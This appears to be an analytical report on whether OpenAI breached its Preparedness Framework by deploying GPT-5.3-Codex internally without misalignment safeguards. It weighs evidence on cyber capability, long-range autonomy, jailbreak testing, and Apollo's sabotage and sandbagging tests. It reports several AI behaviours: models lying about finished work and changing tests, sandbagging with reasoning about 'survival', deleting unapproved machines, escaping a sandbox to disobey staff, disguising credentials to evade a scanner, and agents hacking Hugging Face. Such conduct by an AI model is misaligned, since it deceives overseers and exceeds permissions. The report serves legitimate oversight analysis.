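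Irregular leans towards the first explanation. It called High "a conservative deployment posture" and noted that the model had completed none of its longer, multi-stage scenarios. It also concluded that the model eases bottlenecks for human attackers when tasks are clearly defined, and notably helps moderately skilled attackers. The framework's definition of High refers to removing bottlenecks, which is a stronger effect of the same kind.

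### Why OpenAI could not rule High out

OpenAI calls the pass marks on its three tests "canary thresholds". It treats passing all three as necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. Failing any of them shows that a model lacks something a High model would need, but the tests are easier than real attacks, so a model might pass them all without being High.

For earlier models, weak test results counted against a High rating. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short on the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench. OpenAI reported at the time that the Safety Advisory Group had advised against a High rating and recommended making the cyber tests more difficult. A month later, the group and OpenAI's leadership judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all the tests, so OpenAI had no test result it could use to rule out High capability.

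OpenAI could have looked for stronger evidence before it decided. The framework lets the Safety Advisory Group ask for a "deep dive", such as a detailed study by outside experts, when automated tests are inconclusive. OpenAI brought in Irregular, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran long tests of the model's cyber skills. Neither gave OpenAI grounds to rule out High, so it treated the model as High as a precaution.

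That course also let OpenAI release the model without first resolving a hard question of measurement, provided that the model had the safeguards a High model needs.

### Whether a precaution carries lighter duties

A defender of OpenAI might argue that a precautionary rating should carry fewer obligations than a confirmed one. The framework requires safeguards for systems that "reach High capability", and OpenAI never found that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached it. On this argument, the safeguards were voluntary and OpenAI could choose which ones to apply.

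The wording gives the argument some support, but the rest of the process mostly counts against it. Under the framework, once the Safety Advisory Group has seen the test results, it can decide that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend the corresponding safeguards, decide that it has not, or ask for more research. The framework mentions deciding that a model is below the threshold only for cases where the automated test results fell short of their marks. The list of options is not exhaustive, but nothing in it suggests a provisional rating with reduced safeguards.

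OpenAI also made no such reduction when it said in the system card that the rating activated the associated safeguards. On misuse, the company followed the full procedure for a confirmed High model, so it could not reasonably treat the same rating as optional for misalignment.

Reducing a developer's duties when its model's capability is in doubt would also create a bad incentive, because developers with poor tests would have fewer duties than those with good tests.

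OpenAI has since kept to the stricter approach. In March 2026, it treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in cybersecurity and again wrote that it could not be certain of the model's abilities, even though the model scored lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench and passed 11 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios. In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, the framework's upper threshold, in Astra, then an unreleased model. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and that it had begun monitoring all of the model's work as an agent for misalignment. These decisions came after the complaint, so they cannot prove what OpenAI understood in February, but they do show that it later treated being unable to rule out a capability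 as a reason to take full precautions.

The uncertainty about the rating affects how serious any breach was more than whether there was one. If GPT-5.3-Codex was not really High, using it inside OpenAI without the safeguards was less dangerous than the rating implies.

### The misuse safeguards and their limits

To limit misuse, OpenAI backs up the model's refusal training and the conversation monitor with account enforcement and identity checks. Any logged-in user can use the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, but frequent users must verify their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber to keep that access. OpenAI can warn, restrict or ban an account that builds up a record of risky use.

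OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately difficult examples. It caught 77.8% of the user messages and 88.8% of the model's answers that it should have flagged. Only about a quarter of the answers it flagged were real violations.

The outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and submitted 21. Six were complete, and another 14 worked on at least two-thirds of the requests in the test set. The testers spent another 2,151 hours looking for forbidden material that the monitor had missed. They reported 279 suspected cases, and experts confirmed 132. OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

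OpenAI accepted that the monitor still needed strengthening. It judged the remaining risk low enough because such jailbreaks take effort to find, and because it can still detect and ban the people who use them and fix those that become public. The testers had used earlier models with the monitor, though OpenAI doubted that the new model would change the results much.

These weaknesses might support a different complaint, that OpenAI's misuse safeguards did not meet the High standard. The Midas Project's central charge, as Nolan reported it, is about misalignment. That charge would be the same even if the testers had found no jailbreaks, because an identity check on customers cannot restrain an agent that OpenAI's own staff are running.

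## Evidence on whether the model had long-range autonomy

OpenAI says its framework requires misalignment safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. On that reading, GPT-5.3-Codex was exempt only if it lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model lacked it, but had no direct test for this capability, and the published evidence is mixed.

### A capability without a test

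OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy is demanding, because the model must be able to realise a High-level threat without human direction. A coding agent that works alone on a website for a day does not necessarily qualify. The definition might still cover a model that cannot run for days, because some threats may need less time than others. OpenAI describes the most serious cyber operations as sustained campaigns that combine several skills over time, but getting past the monitoring on OpenAI's own systems, the risk that the framework links to autonomy, could take far fewer steps.

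In the system card, OpenAI said that it did not "currently have robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxy evaluations, of which it named only TerminalBench. OpenAI had not settled how much autonomy would require the safeguards, so no score would have obliged it to conclude that the model had reached that level.

OpenAI added that its existing safety tests give some information about longer tasks because they use compaction, which condenses the record of a model's work so that the model can continue working when its memory fills up.

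### What TerminalBench measures

TerminalBench (usually written Terminal-Bench) tests how well an AI agent can work in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands to a computer. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), a paper about training models for such work, calls it the standard benchmark for terminal agents. Version 2.0 has 89 hand-made tasks in areas such as software engineering, security, system administration and scientific computing.

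For each task, the agent gets a written instruction and an isolated computing environment. It must finish a whole job, such as compiling a program, training a small model or repairing a faulty configuration, rather than write one function. Automatic tests then check the result.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%, equivalent to about 69 of the 89 tasks, compared with 64.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 62.2% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI published these figures in its release announcement, where it called the new score an industry high.

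The benchmark is a reasonable proxy for part of long-range autonomy, because the agent has to choose its own steps, use tools and recover from errors. But the agent is given a clearly stated goal, faces no defender and doesn't have to deceive anyone. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which proposes a competing benchmark, argues that tasks in existing terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers do, so high scores may not reflect competence even at routine work. GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 77.3% therefore doesn't show that it could run an attack by itself.

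GPT-5.3-Codex far exceeded the previous best score on TerminalBench, the only proxy for long-range autonomy that OpenAI named. But TerminalBench is easier than real long-range work, so, as with OpenAI's cyber benchmarks, a high score does not settle whether the model had the capability. The result therefore gives no positive support to OpenAI's claim that the model lacked it. OpenAI may have had better evidence from proxies it did not name.

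### Signs of sustained independent work

OpenAI's own system card contains some of the best evidence that the model had long-range autonomy. In it, OpenAI wrote that the model's results in the Cyber Range tests, where it attacks simulated networks, suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency".

In one scenario that illustrates the improvement, the model had to control a target computer through an intermediate machine, over connections that kept failing. The attack was fairly simple to understand but hard to carry out, because the model had to guess, wait and keep checking which channels worked. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI had seen do this reliably. "Improved" only compares the model with its predecessors, so OpenAI could say without contradiction that the model was more autonomous than they were but still lacked long-range autonomy. Without a threshold,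 though, it is hard to say how much autonomy would have qualified.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran much longer tests, in which its staff used GPT-5.3-Codex to look for unknown bugs in open and closed source software. OpenAI reported that the model kept making meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks across many rounds of compaction, and was still finding new results after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Irregular set its own tests to compact the record every 100,000 tokens. At that rate, a run of 50 million tokens would involve about 500 compactions.

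CAISI's result is the strongest evidence that the model could stay on a task. It is weaker evidence that the model could do so without direction, because CAISI also used its own cyber experts and OpenAI does not say in its summary how often they stepped in. OpenAI also does not say there whether the model had to turn its findings into a complete attack.

OpenAI's marketing also said that GPT-5.3-Codex could build complex games and apps "over the course of days", and that it had improved two games "autonomously over millions of tokens". In the same passage, OpenAI explained that people had given the model generic follow-up prompts chosen beforehand, such as "fix the bug". These kept the model going without telling it how to proceed. Three months earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests.

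Early users described similar work. Mowshowitz quotes a programmer, Christopher Ehrlich, who had the model translate the 1989 game SimCity from one programming language to another over several days. Ehrlich did not read the code and gave "very little steering". But he said that the model would still lie about finishing work and change tests so that they passed, and that he had kept it on course by automatically comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. His project shows that the model could work for a long time with little human attention when software could check each step, but an agent breaking into an unfamiliar network would have no such check.

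### METR's time horizons

The Midas Project bases its argument about autonomy on the performance of an earlier OpenAI model, which had already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks. Nolan does not name the benchmarks, but the description fits the work of METR, a research organisation that measures the autonomous abilities of AI models. METR added GPT-5.2 to its published results on 4 February, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex.

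METR expresses its results as a time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that estimate. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

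A simple curve of this kind is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of 6.5 hours and, for illustration, let b equal 1. The curve gives the model an 87% chance on a task that takes a person one hour, 50% on a task of 6.5 hours, and 20% on a task of 26 hours.

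Real results are less smooth. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's first published figures were 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to the blogger akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, reached 14.5 hours. GPT-5.2 had held the record until then, as the Midas Project's argument implies.

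Six minutes is far too small a difference to support the blogger's claim that the new Codex result was a regression. METR's best estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. A proportionally wide range around 6.5 hours would run from about three to 14 hours. The February figures are also approximate because METR corrected a statistical mistake on 3 March that had affected its measurements. The safest conclusion is that GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as GPT-5.2.

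METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long a person would need to do them. METR says explicitly that it is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and agents are often several times faster than people when they succeed. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear goals that software can score, and agents do worse on messier work. A horizon of 6.5 hours shows that the model could often complete substantial technical jobs alone, but it is far from enough to show that the model could conduct a covert attack.

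A 50% success rate is also low for an agent that has to avoid detection, because one failed attempt might expose it. But a model in a large internal deployment runs many times, so if it tended to misbehave, it would have many chances to succeed.

METR does not count a search through millions of words as one long task, because many people could each search a part separately. By the same reasoning, if CAISI's bug hunt consisted largely of separate searches, 50 million tokens of work would be better evidence of the model's ability to keep working than of its ability to plan. OpenAI's description of continued progress on difficult tasks suggests that the hunt involved more than separate searches, but does not prove it.

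METR's earlier post on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max offers OpenAI some support. METR judged that model a low-risk, incremental improvement with respect to automating AI research and models copying themselves outside human control. However, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post, and the model had a much shorter time horizon. METR also warned in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, that the best models could do most of its expanded set of tasks, so it could not measure the limits of the newest models very precisely.

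### Where the model fell short

The strongest evidence for OpenAI is that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which is closer to the definition of long-range autonomy than either TerminalBench or METR's tasks. Each scenario has several stages, and the model has to plan an operation, choose between branching paths, respect constraints and recover when it meets unexpected conditions.

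Irregular reported that the model often made partial progress, for example by finding a plausible way into a system, but then "consistently failed to maintain coherent reasoning across multiple stages" or to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. Its performance fell when a task needed prolonged coordination or quick decisions. A model would need these abilities to pursue a plan against OpenAI's controls without help.

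Irregular limited each run to 1,000 steps, so the model might have completed some of the scenarios with more steps. However, more steps would not obviously fix a failure to revise a mistaken plan. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any single round of capability testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because better tools and prompts may bring out more capability.

The model also tended to stop early on Irregular's shorter challenges. OpenAI reported that the model often gave up or asked for hints, despite instructions not to, and that Irregular then used a command to make it continue. A model is less autonomous if it needs a person to restart it, but a short script could have sent the command, which gave no help with the challenge itself. The model might also have stopped because it was trained as a coding assistant to check with its user, in which case the stopping would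 be weak evidence about what it could do.

A test of AI research skill also gives OpenAI a little support. In it, a model tries to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly below GPT-5.2-Codex, so its gains on TerminalBench did not carry over to every difficult technical task.

OpenAI also relied on the judgement of its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, as the framework allows. These experts could have drawn on months of records, unavailable to outsiders, of how Codex models behaved inside the company. But OpenAI has not published their reasoning or said what level of autonomy they were looking for, so their judgement is some evidence for OpenAI's claim, but outsiders cannot check it.

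The tests suggest that GPT-5.3-Codex could work for a long time on a well-defined technical problem but was poor at managing an operation as circumstances changed. It probably could not have carried out a major cyberattack from start to finish without help. It is less clear whether it could have evaded one company's internal monitoring, since none of the published tests of autonomy measured that ability.

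### Two ways of treating doubt

OpenAI described its uncertainty about autonomy differently from its uncertainty about hacking. The table shows how it treated three capabilities in the system card.

| Capability | How OpenAI tested it | Had OpenAI set a threshold? | What OpenAI concluded | How OpenAI treated the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Three benchmarks and outside tests | Yes | It could not rule out High | As High |
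| AI self-improvement | Two benchmarks | Yes | It could rule out High | As below High |
| Long-range autonomy | Proxies such as TerminalBench | No | It did not yet have evidence of the capability | As lacking the capability |

OpenAI applied safeguards because it was unsure about the model's cybersecurity capabilities, but it treated doubt about the model's autonomy as a reason to conclude that safeguards were not needed. Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to apply the cybersecurity rule to autonomy too. He points out that OpenAI had said ten months earlier that it needed to develop a test for autonomy, and he calls the proxies "clearly inadequate".

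Mowshowitz also quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode on the same point. Noam Brown of OpenAI had criticised Anthropic for using improvised judgements when it decided to release Claude Opus 4.6. Calvin called the criticism valid but asked why it did not apply "with at least equal force" to OpenAI's finding on autonomy.

OpenAI's best reply is that its framework treated the two capabilities differently. Cybersecurity was a tracked category with a threshold, and OpenAI had chosen pass marks for its tests. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because the model passed them all, not simply because the company was unsure. Long-range autonomy was a research category with no threshold, so the framework has no such rating as Mowshowitz's "High in autonomy". If OpenAI had to assume that its models had every capability it could not measure, it would also have to assume that they could copy themselves and survive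 in the wild, or secretly sabotage their own safeguards. Precaution would then apply to almost any model, and testing would make little difference.

That is a good reason not to treat pure ignorance as evidence, but OpenAI had some evidence about autonomy. It had a record score on its chosen proxy, its own remark about the Cyber Range and CAISI's report of progress over tens of hours, while Irregular's evidence pointed the other way. Together, this suggests that the model's autonomy was in doubt, as its hacking ability was.

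OpenAI can reasonably say that long-range autonomy was too poorly understood to have a threshold, but that makes it much harder to justify treating the evidence that the model lacked it as strong enough to remove a safeguard.

Elsewhere, the framework favours caution in such cases. The appendix on misaligned models leaves it to the developer to show that its model lacks autonomy, which a lack of evidence for autonomy would not do. Sandbagging, or misleading performance on tests, is a research category like long-range autonomy. For sandbagging, OpenAI proposes either finding a test method that overcomes it or using "a conservative upper bound" on the model's results. OpenAI did not write the same instruction for autonomy, but it clearly thought caution could apply to a capability without a formal threshold.

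The cyber rating raises the most serious problem. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out "automation of end-to-end operations" by GPT-5.3-Codex. That capability overlaps heavily with OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, which gives a cyberattack as its example. If OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate an entire attack, it is hard to see how it could rule out long-range autonomy.

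The overlap is not complete, but the differences do little to help OpenAI. The definition of autonomy includes deceiving people when an attack requires it, but not every attack does. OpenAI could also argue that a model automating an attack on an operator's orders still has a human directing it, but a person who only names the target at the start is hardly directing the steps that follow.

The inconsistency is clear from Irregular's finding that the model completed no CyScenarioBench scenario. OpenAI knew this and still decided that it could not rule out High cyber capability. The scenarios test both hacking and sustained planning, so it is hard to treat the same result as stronger evidence against autonomy than against cyber capability.

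The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said in July that a later OpenAI model "clearly has long-range autonomy", as Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026). That does not show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. The evidence available at its release gave OpenAI grounds to think the model probably lacked long-range autonomy, but not to rule it out. OpenAI's own reading of the framework therefore excuses the release only if it was enough that the model probably lacked this capability, and OpenAI did not accept that standard for cybersecurity.

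## Evidence on misalignment and on monitoring inside OpenAI

OpenAI had some protection against misbehaviour by GPT-5.3-Codex when it released the model. If that protection served the same purpose as the disputed safeguards, the lack of a Safeguards Report on internal deployment would be little more than a documentation failure. OpenAI also had evidence that the model rarely misbehaved, which could make the safeguards look unnecessary.

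### What protected OpenAI from its own model

Codex models had been more likely to try to destroy data when they came across edits a user had made during a task. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. The training reduces this kind of careless damage but does little to stop a model that deliberately works against its supervisors.

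OpenAI's security controls, which it uses to keep adversaries from stealing a model's weights, would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere. They would do much less to stop a model from sabotaging research, because an agent working on research code has permission to change it.

OpenAI had also been monitoring its internal use of coding models for about five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring was not enough to support a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, partly because it could not stop a model from subverting other safeguards.

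If staff discover through after-the-fact monitoring that an agent has been deleting files or misreporting results, they can retrain the model or withdraw it before it does worse. But the framework lets a developer rely on oversight that would both catch and stop a misaligned model, and this monitoring could at best catch one after the first serious incident had already happened.

These measures were therefore not the disputed safeguards, and OpenAI did not say they were. It said it was accelerating its work on internal deployment "ahead of more capable systems", which implies that it thought GPT-5.3-Codex did not yet need that work to be finished.

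### Apollo Research's tests

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, evaluated a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex. It measured how well the model could sabotage AI research when told to, and how often the model deceived people or deliberately underperformed.

In the sabotage tests, Apollo gave the model short machine-learning tasks in a sandbox and explicitly told it to compromise another model through fine-tuning (further training). The goal might be to insert a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) or to make the other model deliberately underperform. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex substantially outperformed human experts and the earlier models Apollo had tested.

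The score averages the best of ten attempts at each task, so it measures peak ability. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt either succeeds or fails completely. A model that succeeded one time in five would have at least one success in ten attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89), so it would score about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex while failing most of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that a later model scored 0.74 on its best of ten attempts but 0.56 on average.

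Apollo also looked for "covert action", its term for deliberately misleading users or developers about something that matters to them, or hiding it from them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex did this rarely, at rates similar to GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. In a later system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking deceived people in about 1% of tests that did not nudge it to, a rate it called comparable to that of GPT-5.3-Codex. The rate could be much higher in particular situations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex lied about completing an impossible programming task in 10% of samples.

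The model also sometimes sandbagged, deliberately giving worse answers to questions that tested its knowledge of subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the prompt had given it no goal that would explain this. Apollo documented cases in which the model's reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. These passages weaken the assumption that a model tries its best on safety tests, though they are too few to show that the model had a lasting aim of survival. OpenAI relied on tests for much of its case that the model lacked long-range autonomy. No published result suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex held back on those autonomy tests.

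OpenAI disclosed the limits of the sabotage results. The tasks were far simpler than real research, and Apollo did not test whether the model could hide its sabotage or succeed under realistic monitoring. Apollo had also told the model to cause damage, so a high score is not evidence that it would do so without instructions.

Apollo warned that the model's improvement might reduce confidence in safety arguments that "rely primarily on inability". OpenAI relied largely on such an argument to justify leaving out the safeguards, saying that the model lacked the autonomy needed for a serious attempt at sabotage. Apollo's tasks were short, so the results do not show that the model had long-range autonomy, but they raise the question of whether all sabotage needs it. An agent asked to fine-tune a model could corrupt it within that single assignment, without a long plan.

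OpenAI could reply that one corrupted model is far from causing severe harm, because staff would test it before relying on it. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends on staff's checks and no longer on the limits of the model's abilities.

### The evidence that the model rarely misbehaved

OpenAI wrote in the system card that its monitoring suggested GPT-5.3-Codex had "a low propensity for misalignment", but it gave no figures there. SecurityBrief New Zealand later reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories (records of an agent's work) over five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and many of those came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. The monitoring system had also flagged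 every interaction that employees reported separately.

This is substantial evidence. If something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 10 million trajectories, that is fewer than three cases in 10 million. The calculation assumes that the monitoring would have caught every case, which nobody can confirm, and that future work will resemble past work. The totals probably cover several models, so they are weaker evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex.

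Apollo's finding that covert action was rare supports the same conclusion, but less strongly, because models can sometimes recognise a test. OpenAI later reported that a pre-release version of GPT-5.3-Codex showed clear signs of doing so in 11.7% of Apollo's samples. OpenAI's internal evidence is more useful on this point than the outside tests because records of real work are less prone to this problem.

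### Whether low propensity made the safeguards unnecessary

A defender of OpenAI could argue that a model that almost never tries to cause harm does not need special measures to stop it. OpenAI came close to making this argument when it wrote that it had no evidence of a propensity for misalignment or of long-range autonomy.

The argument runs together three things that a developer needs to estimate separately. Capability is whether the model could cause the harm if it tried. Propensity is how often it would try. Protection is whether something would stop it. A simple model shows how they combine:

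expected incidents = N × p × c × (1 − s)

Here N is the number of times the company runs the model, p is the chance that the model attempts serious harm in one run, c is the chance that it is able to succeed, and s is the chance that a safeguard stops it in time. If N is 10 million and p is three in 10 million, the highest rate consistent with the rule of thumb above, the company should expect three attempts. If the model were able to succeed in one attempt out of ten, the company should expect 0.3 incidents without safeguards, and 0.03 if safeguards stopped nine attempts out of ten.

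The numbers for ability and protection are invented, but the structure of the calculation shows that a low propensity greatly reduces the risk. A company that runs a model millions of times can still benefit from stopping the rare attempt. Monitoring after the fact leaves s close to zero for the first attempt, but it gives the company a better estimate of p and a chance to lower p.

Under the framework, a model's capabilities determine whether OpenAI must have misalignment safeguards. The critics and OpenAI disagree about which capabilities count, but neither reading makes the model's propensity to misbehave a condition, and OpenAI's note about the ambiguous wording does not mention propensity. Evidence that a model behaves well belongs in a Safeguards Report but does not replace the report.

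A practical reason for this arrangement is that propensity can change between versions of a model with similar skills. On Apollo's impossible programming task, GPT-5.4 lied in 7% of samples and GPT-5.5, released seven weeks later, lied in 29%. A company that dropped its safeguards because one model behaved well might have to build them in a hurry for the next one.

The propensity defence therefore does not rebut the charge of breach, but it does affect how serious any breach was. If OpenAI's figures are representative, GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to commit a major act of sabotage during the months when the company used it without the disputed safeguards.

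### How later system cards treated internal deployment

OpenAI also rated its next main models High in cybersecurity, so it faced the same question each time. The table compares its answers and includes Irregular's results on CyScenarioBench, the set of multi-stage attack scenarios on which GPT-5.3-Codex had failed completely. The table ends with GPT-5.6, although OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now also lists cards for GPT-6 models.

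| Model and date of card (2026) | What OpenAI said about long-range autonomy | Safeguards Report on internal deployment | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February | No evidence of it yet, based on proxies such as TerminalBench | None; monitoring would not be adequate for one | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, 5 March | No evidence of it yet, based on TerminalBench and internal use | None mentioned | 11% |
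| GPT-5.5, 23 April | No evidence of it, on the same grounds | None mentioned | About 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July | No statement | None mentioned | 28% |

A month after the complaint, OpenAI reused most of its February passage on "Misalignment risks and internal deployment" in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It left out the note about ambiguous wording and the concession about monitoring, and referred readers to the February card for its work in progress. OpenAI did not restate its reading of the framework but still applied it, treating the model as High in cybersecurity and pointing to the lack of evidence for long-range autonomy. The new card summarises a Safeguards Report on the misuse of cyber skills but mentions none on internal deployment.

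OpenAI now also cited the "limited coherence and goal sustenance" it had seen while monitoring internal use of models such as GPT-5.3-Codex. This is the most direct support OpenAI has published for its February claim, because it comes from observing the disputed model in use inside the company. However, OpenAI gave no figures or examples, and it published this evidence only after the dispute had begun.

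It was weaker evidence about GPT-5.4 itself. OpenAI called the two models similar in capability, but GPT-5.4 solved five of the 11 CyScenarioBench challenges, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. Irregular interpreted the new result as a sign of greater ability in long operations. GPT-5.4's average success rate was still only 11%, so OpenAI could reasonably doubt that the model had long-range autonomy, but it could no longer cite a complete failure on the most relevant outside test.

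For GPT-5.5, in April, OpenAI cut the section to a single paragraph and reached the same conclusion on the same grounds. It also added a better test of propensity, which took real coding sessions from inside the company, stopped each at a chosen point, and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking each continue from there in a simulated environment. This let OpenAI compare the models on realistic work without giving either access to live systems. OpenAI planned to use the method before future large-scale internal deployments, which would remedy one weakness of after-the-fact monitoring.

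OpenAI found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than its predecessor, mostly in minor ways. For example, it sometimes ignored limits on which code it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, or 100 in every million, and neither reached level 4.

OpenAI concluded that there was no evidence of "high severity misalignment" in GPT-5.5 or earlier models. It presumably meant level 4, because in the same card it described testing its monitor on 21 real internal transcripts that it had labelled level 3.

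The safeguards part of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, no longer had a section on internal deployment, and OpenAI did not restore it in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) two weeks later. The Safeguards Report that the July card summarises covers biological, chemical and cyber misuse. OpenAI may have moved its treatment of internal deployment to another document, but the card does not direct readers to one.

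OpenAI published more about how GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, behaved inside the company than it had for earlier models. Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, both in simulated sessions and in real internal use. OpenAI defined these as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring.

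In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it ran its clean-up on three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another, it moved stored access credentials to a different machine without the user's authorisation to restart a stalled job. OpenAI attributed most such behaviour to the model being too persistent in finishing tasks. It said the absolute rates remained low and that it had seen no level 4 behaviour, meaning behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

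Outside tests of sabotage were more favourable. The UK AI Security Institute found no confirmed case in which GPT-5.6 Sol sabotaged AI safety research unprompted. When placed partway through sabotage, the model actively continued it in about 1% of cases, the same rate as GPT-5.5. In 76% of those cases, it did not tell the user what it was doing.

Meanwhile, the evidence that OpenAI's models lacked long-range autonomy had weakened. In the institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had researched software flaws for several days at a time, though in campaigns that were supervised and redirected along the way. METR could not produce a reliable time horizon for the model because it cheated unusually often on the tasks.

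None of these results proves long-range autonomy. The networks were simpler than real ones, and Irregular still found weaknesses in how the model organised an operation. But under OpenAI's own reading of its framework, whether the safeguards are required depends on autonomy, and the GPT-5.6 card contains no finding on it. In February, OpenAI explained why it thought the safeguards were not yet required. By July, an outsider could not tell from the system card whether OpenAI still thought so or had put the safeguards in place.

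## What later OpenAI models did inside the company

Within two weeks of publishing the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which models had broken out of their restrictions during work inside the company. Because these models were newer and stronger than GPT-5.3-Codex, the cases are weak evidence of what that model could do. They are more relevant to whether internal use needed safeguards, and they led OpenAI to start rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

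### The long-running model

OpenAI made the first disclosure on 20 July 2026, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. It had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use by staff, the model did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught, and the company paused access to it.

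In one case, staff asked the model to work on a public benchmark and to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging tool. The benchmark's instructions said to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then followed the benchmark's instructions instead of the staff's. In another case, it disguised a login credential and wrote that it was doing so to get past a security scanner.

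OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. It built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user reviews what happened. It also trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be of low severity. By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks without any serious circumvention.

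A monitor that can interrupt a session is much closer to the disputed safeguards than the after-the-fact monitoring OpenAI had in February. OpenAI added it only after the model had misbehaved. But OpenAI had deliberately kept this deployment small, so the episode does not by itself suggest another breach.

OpenAI wrote in the post that earlier models "would simply stop and return to the user" when they ran into the limits of a sandbox. This helps its case about February. OpenAI did not name those models, but Irregular had also found that GPT-5.3-Codex often gave up early.

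### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, an internal test of hacking skill. They were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got onto it and searched for the test's answers. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an unreleased research model did most of the hacking. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few staff used it.

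The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; the staff on call advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of a shared internal service, and takes it offline |
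| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems prompts a new investigation |
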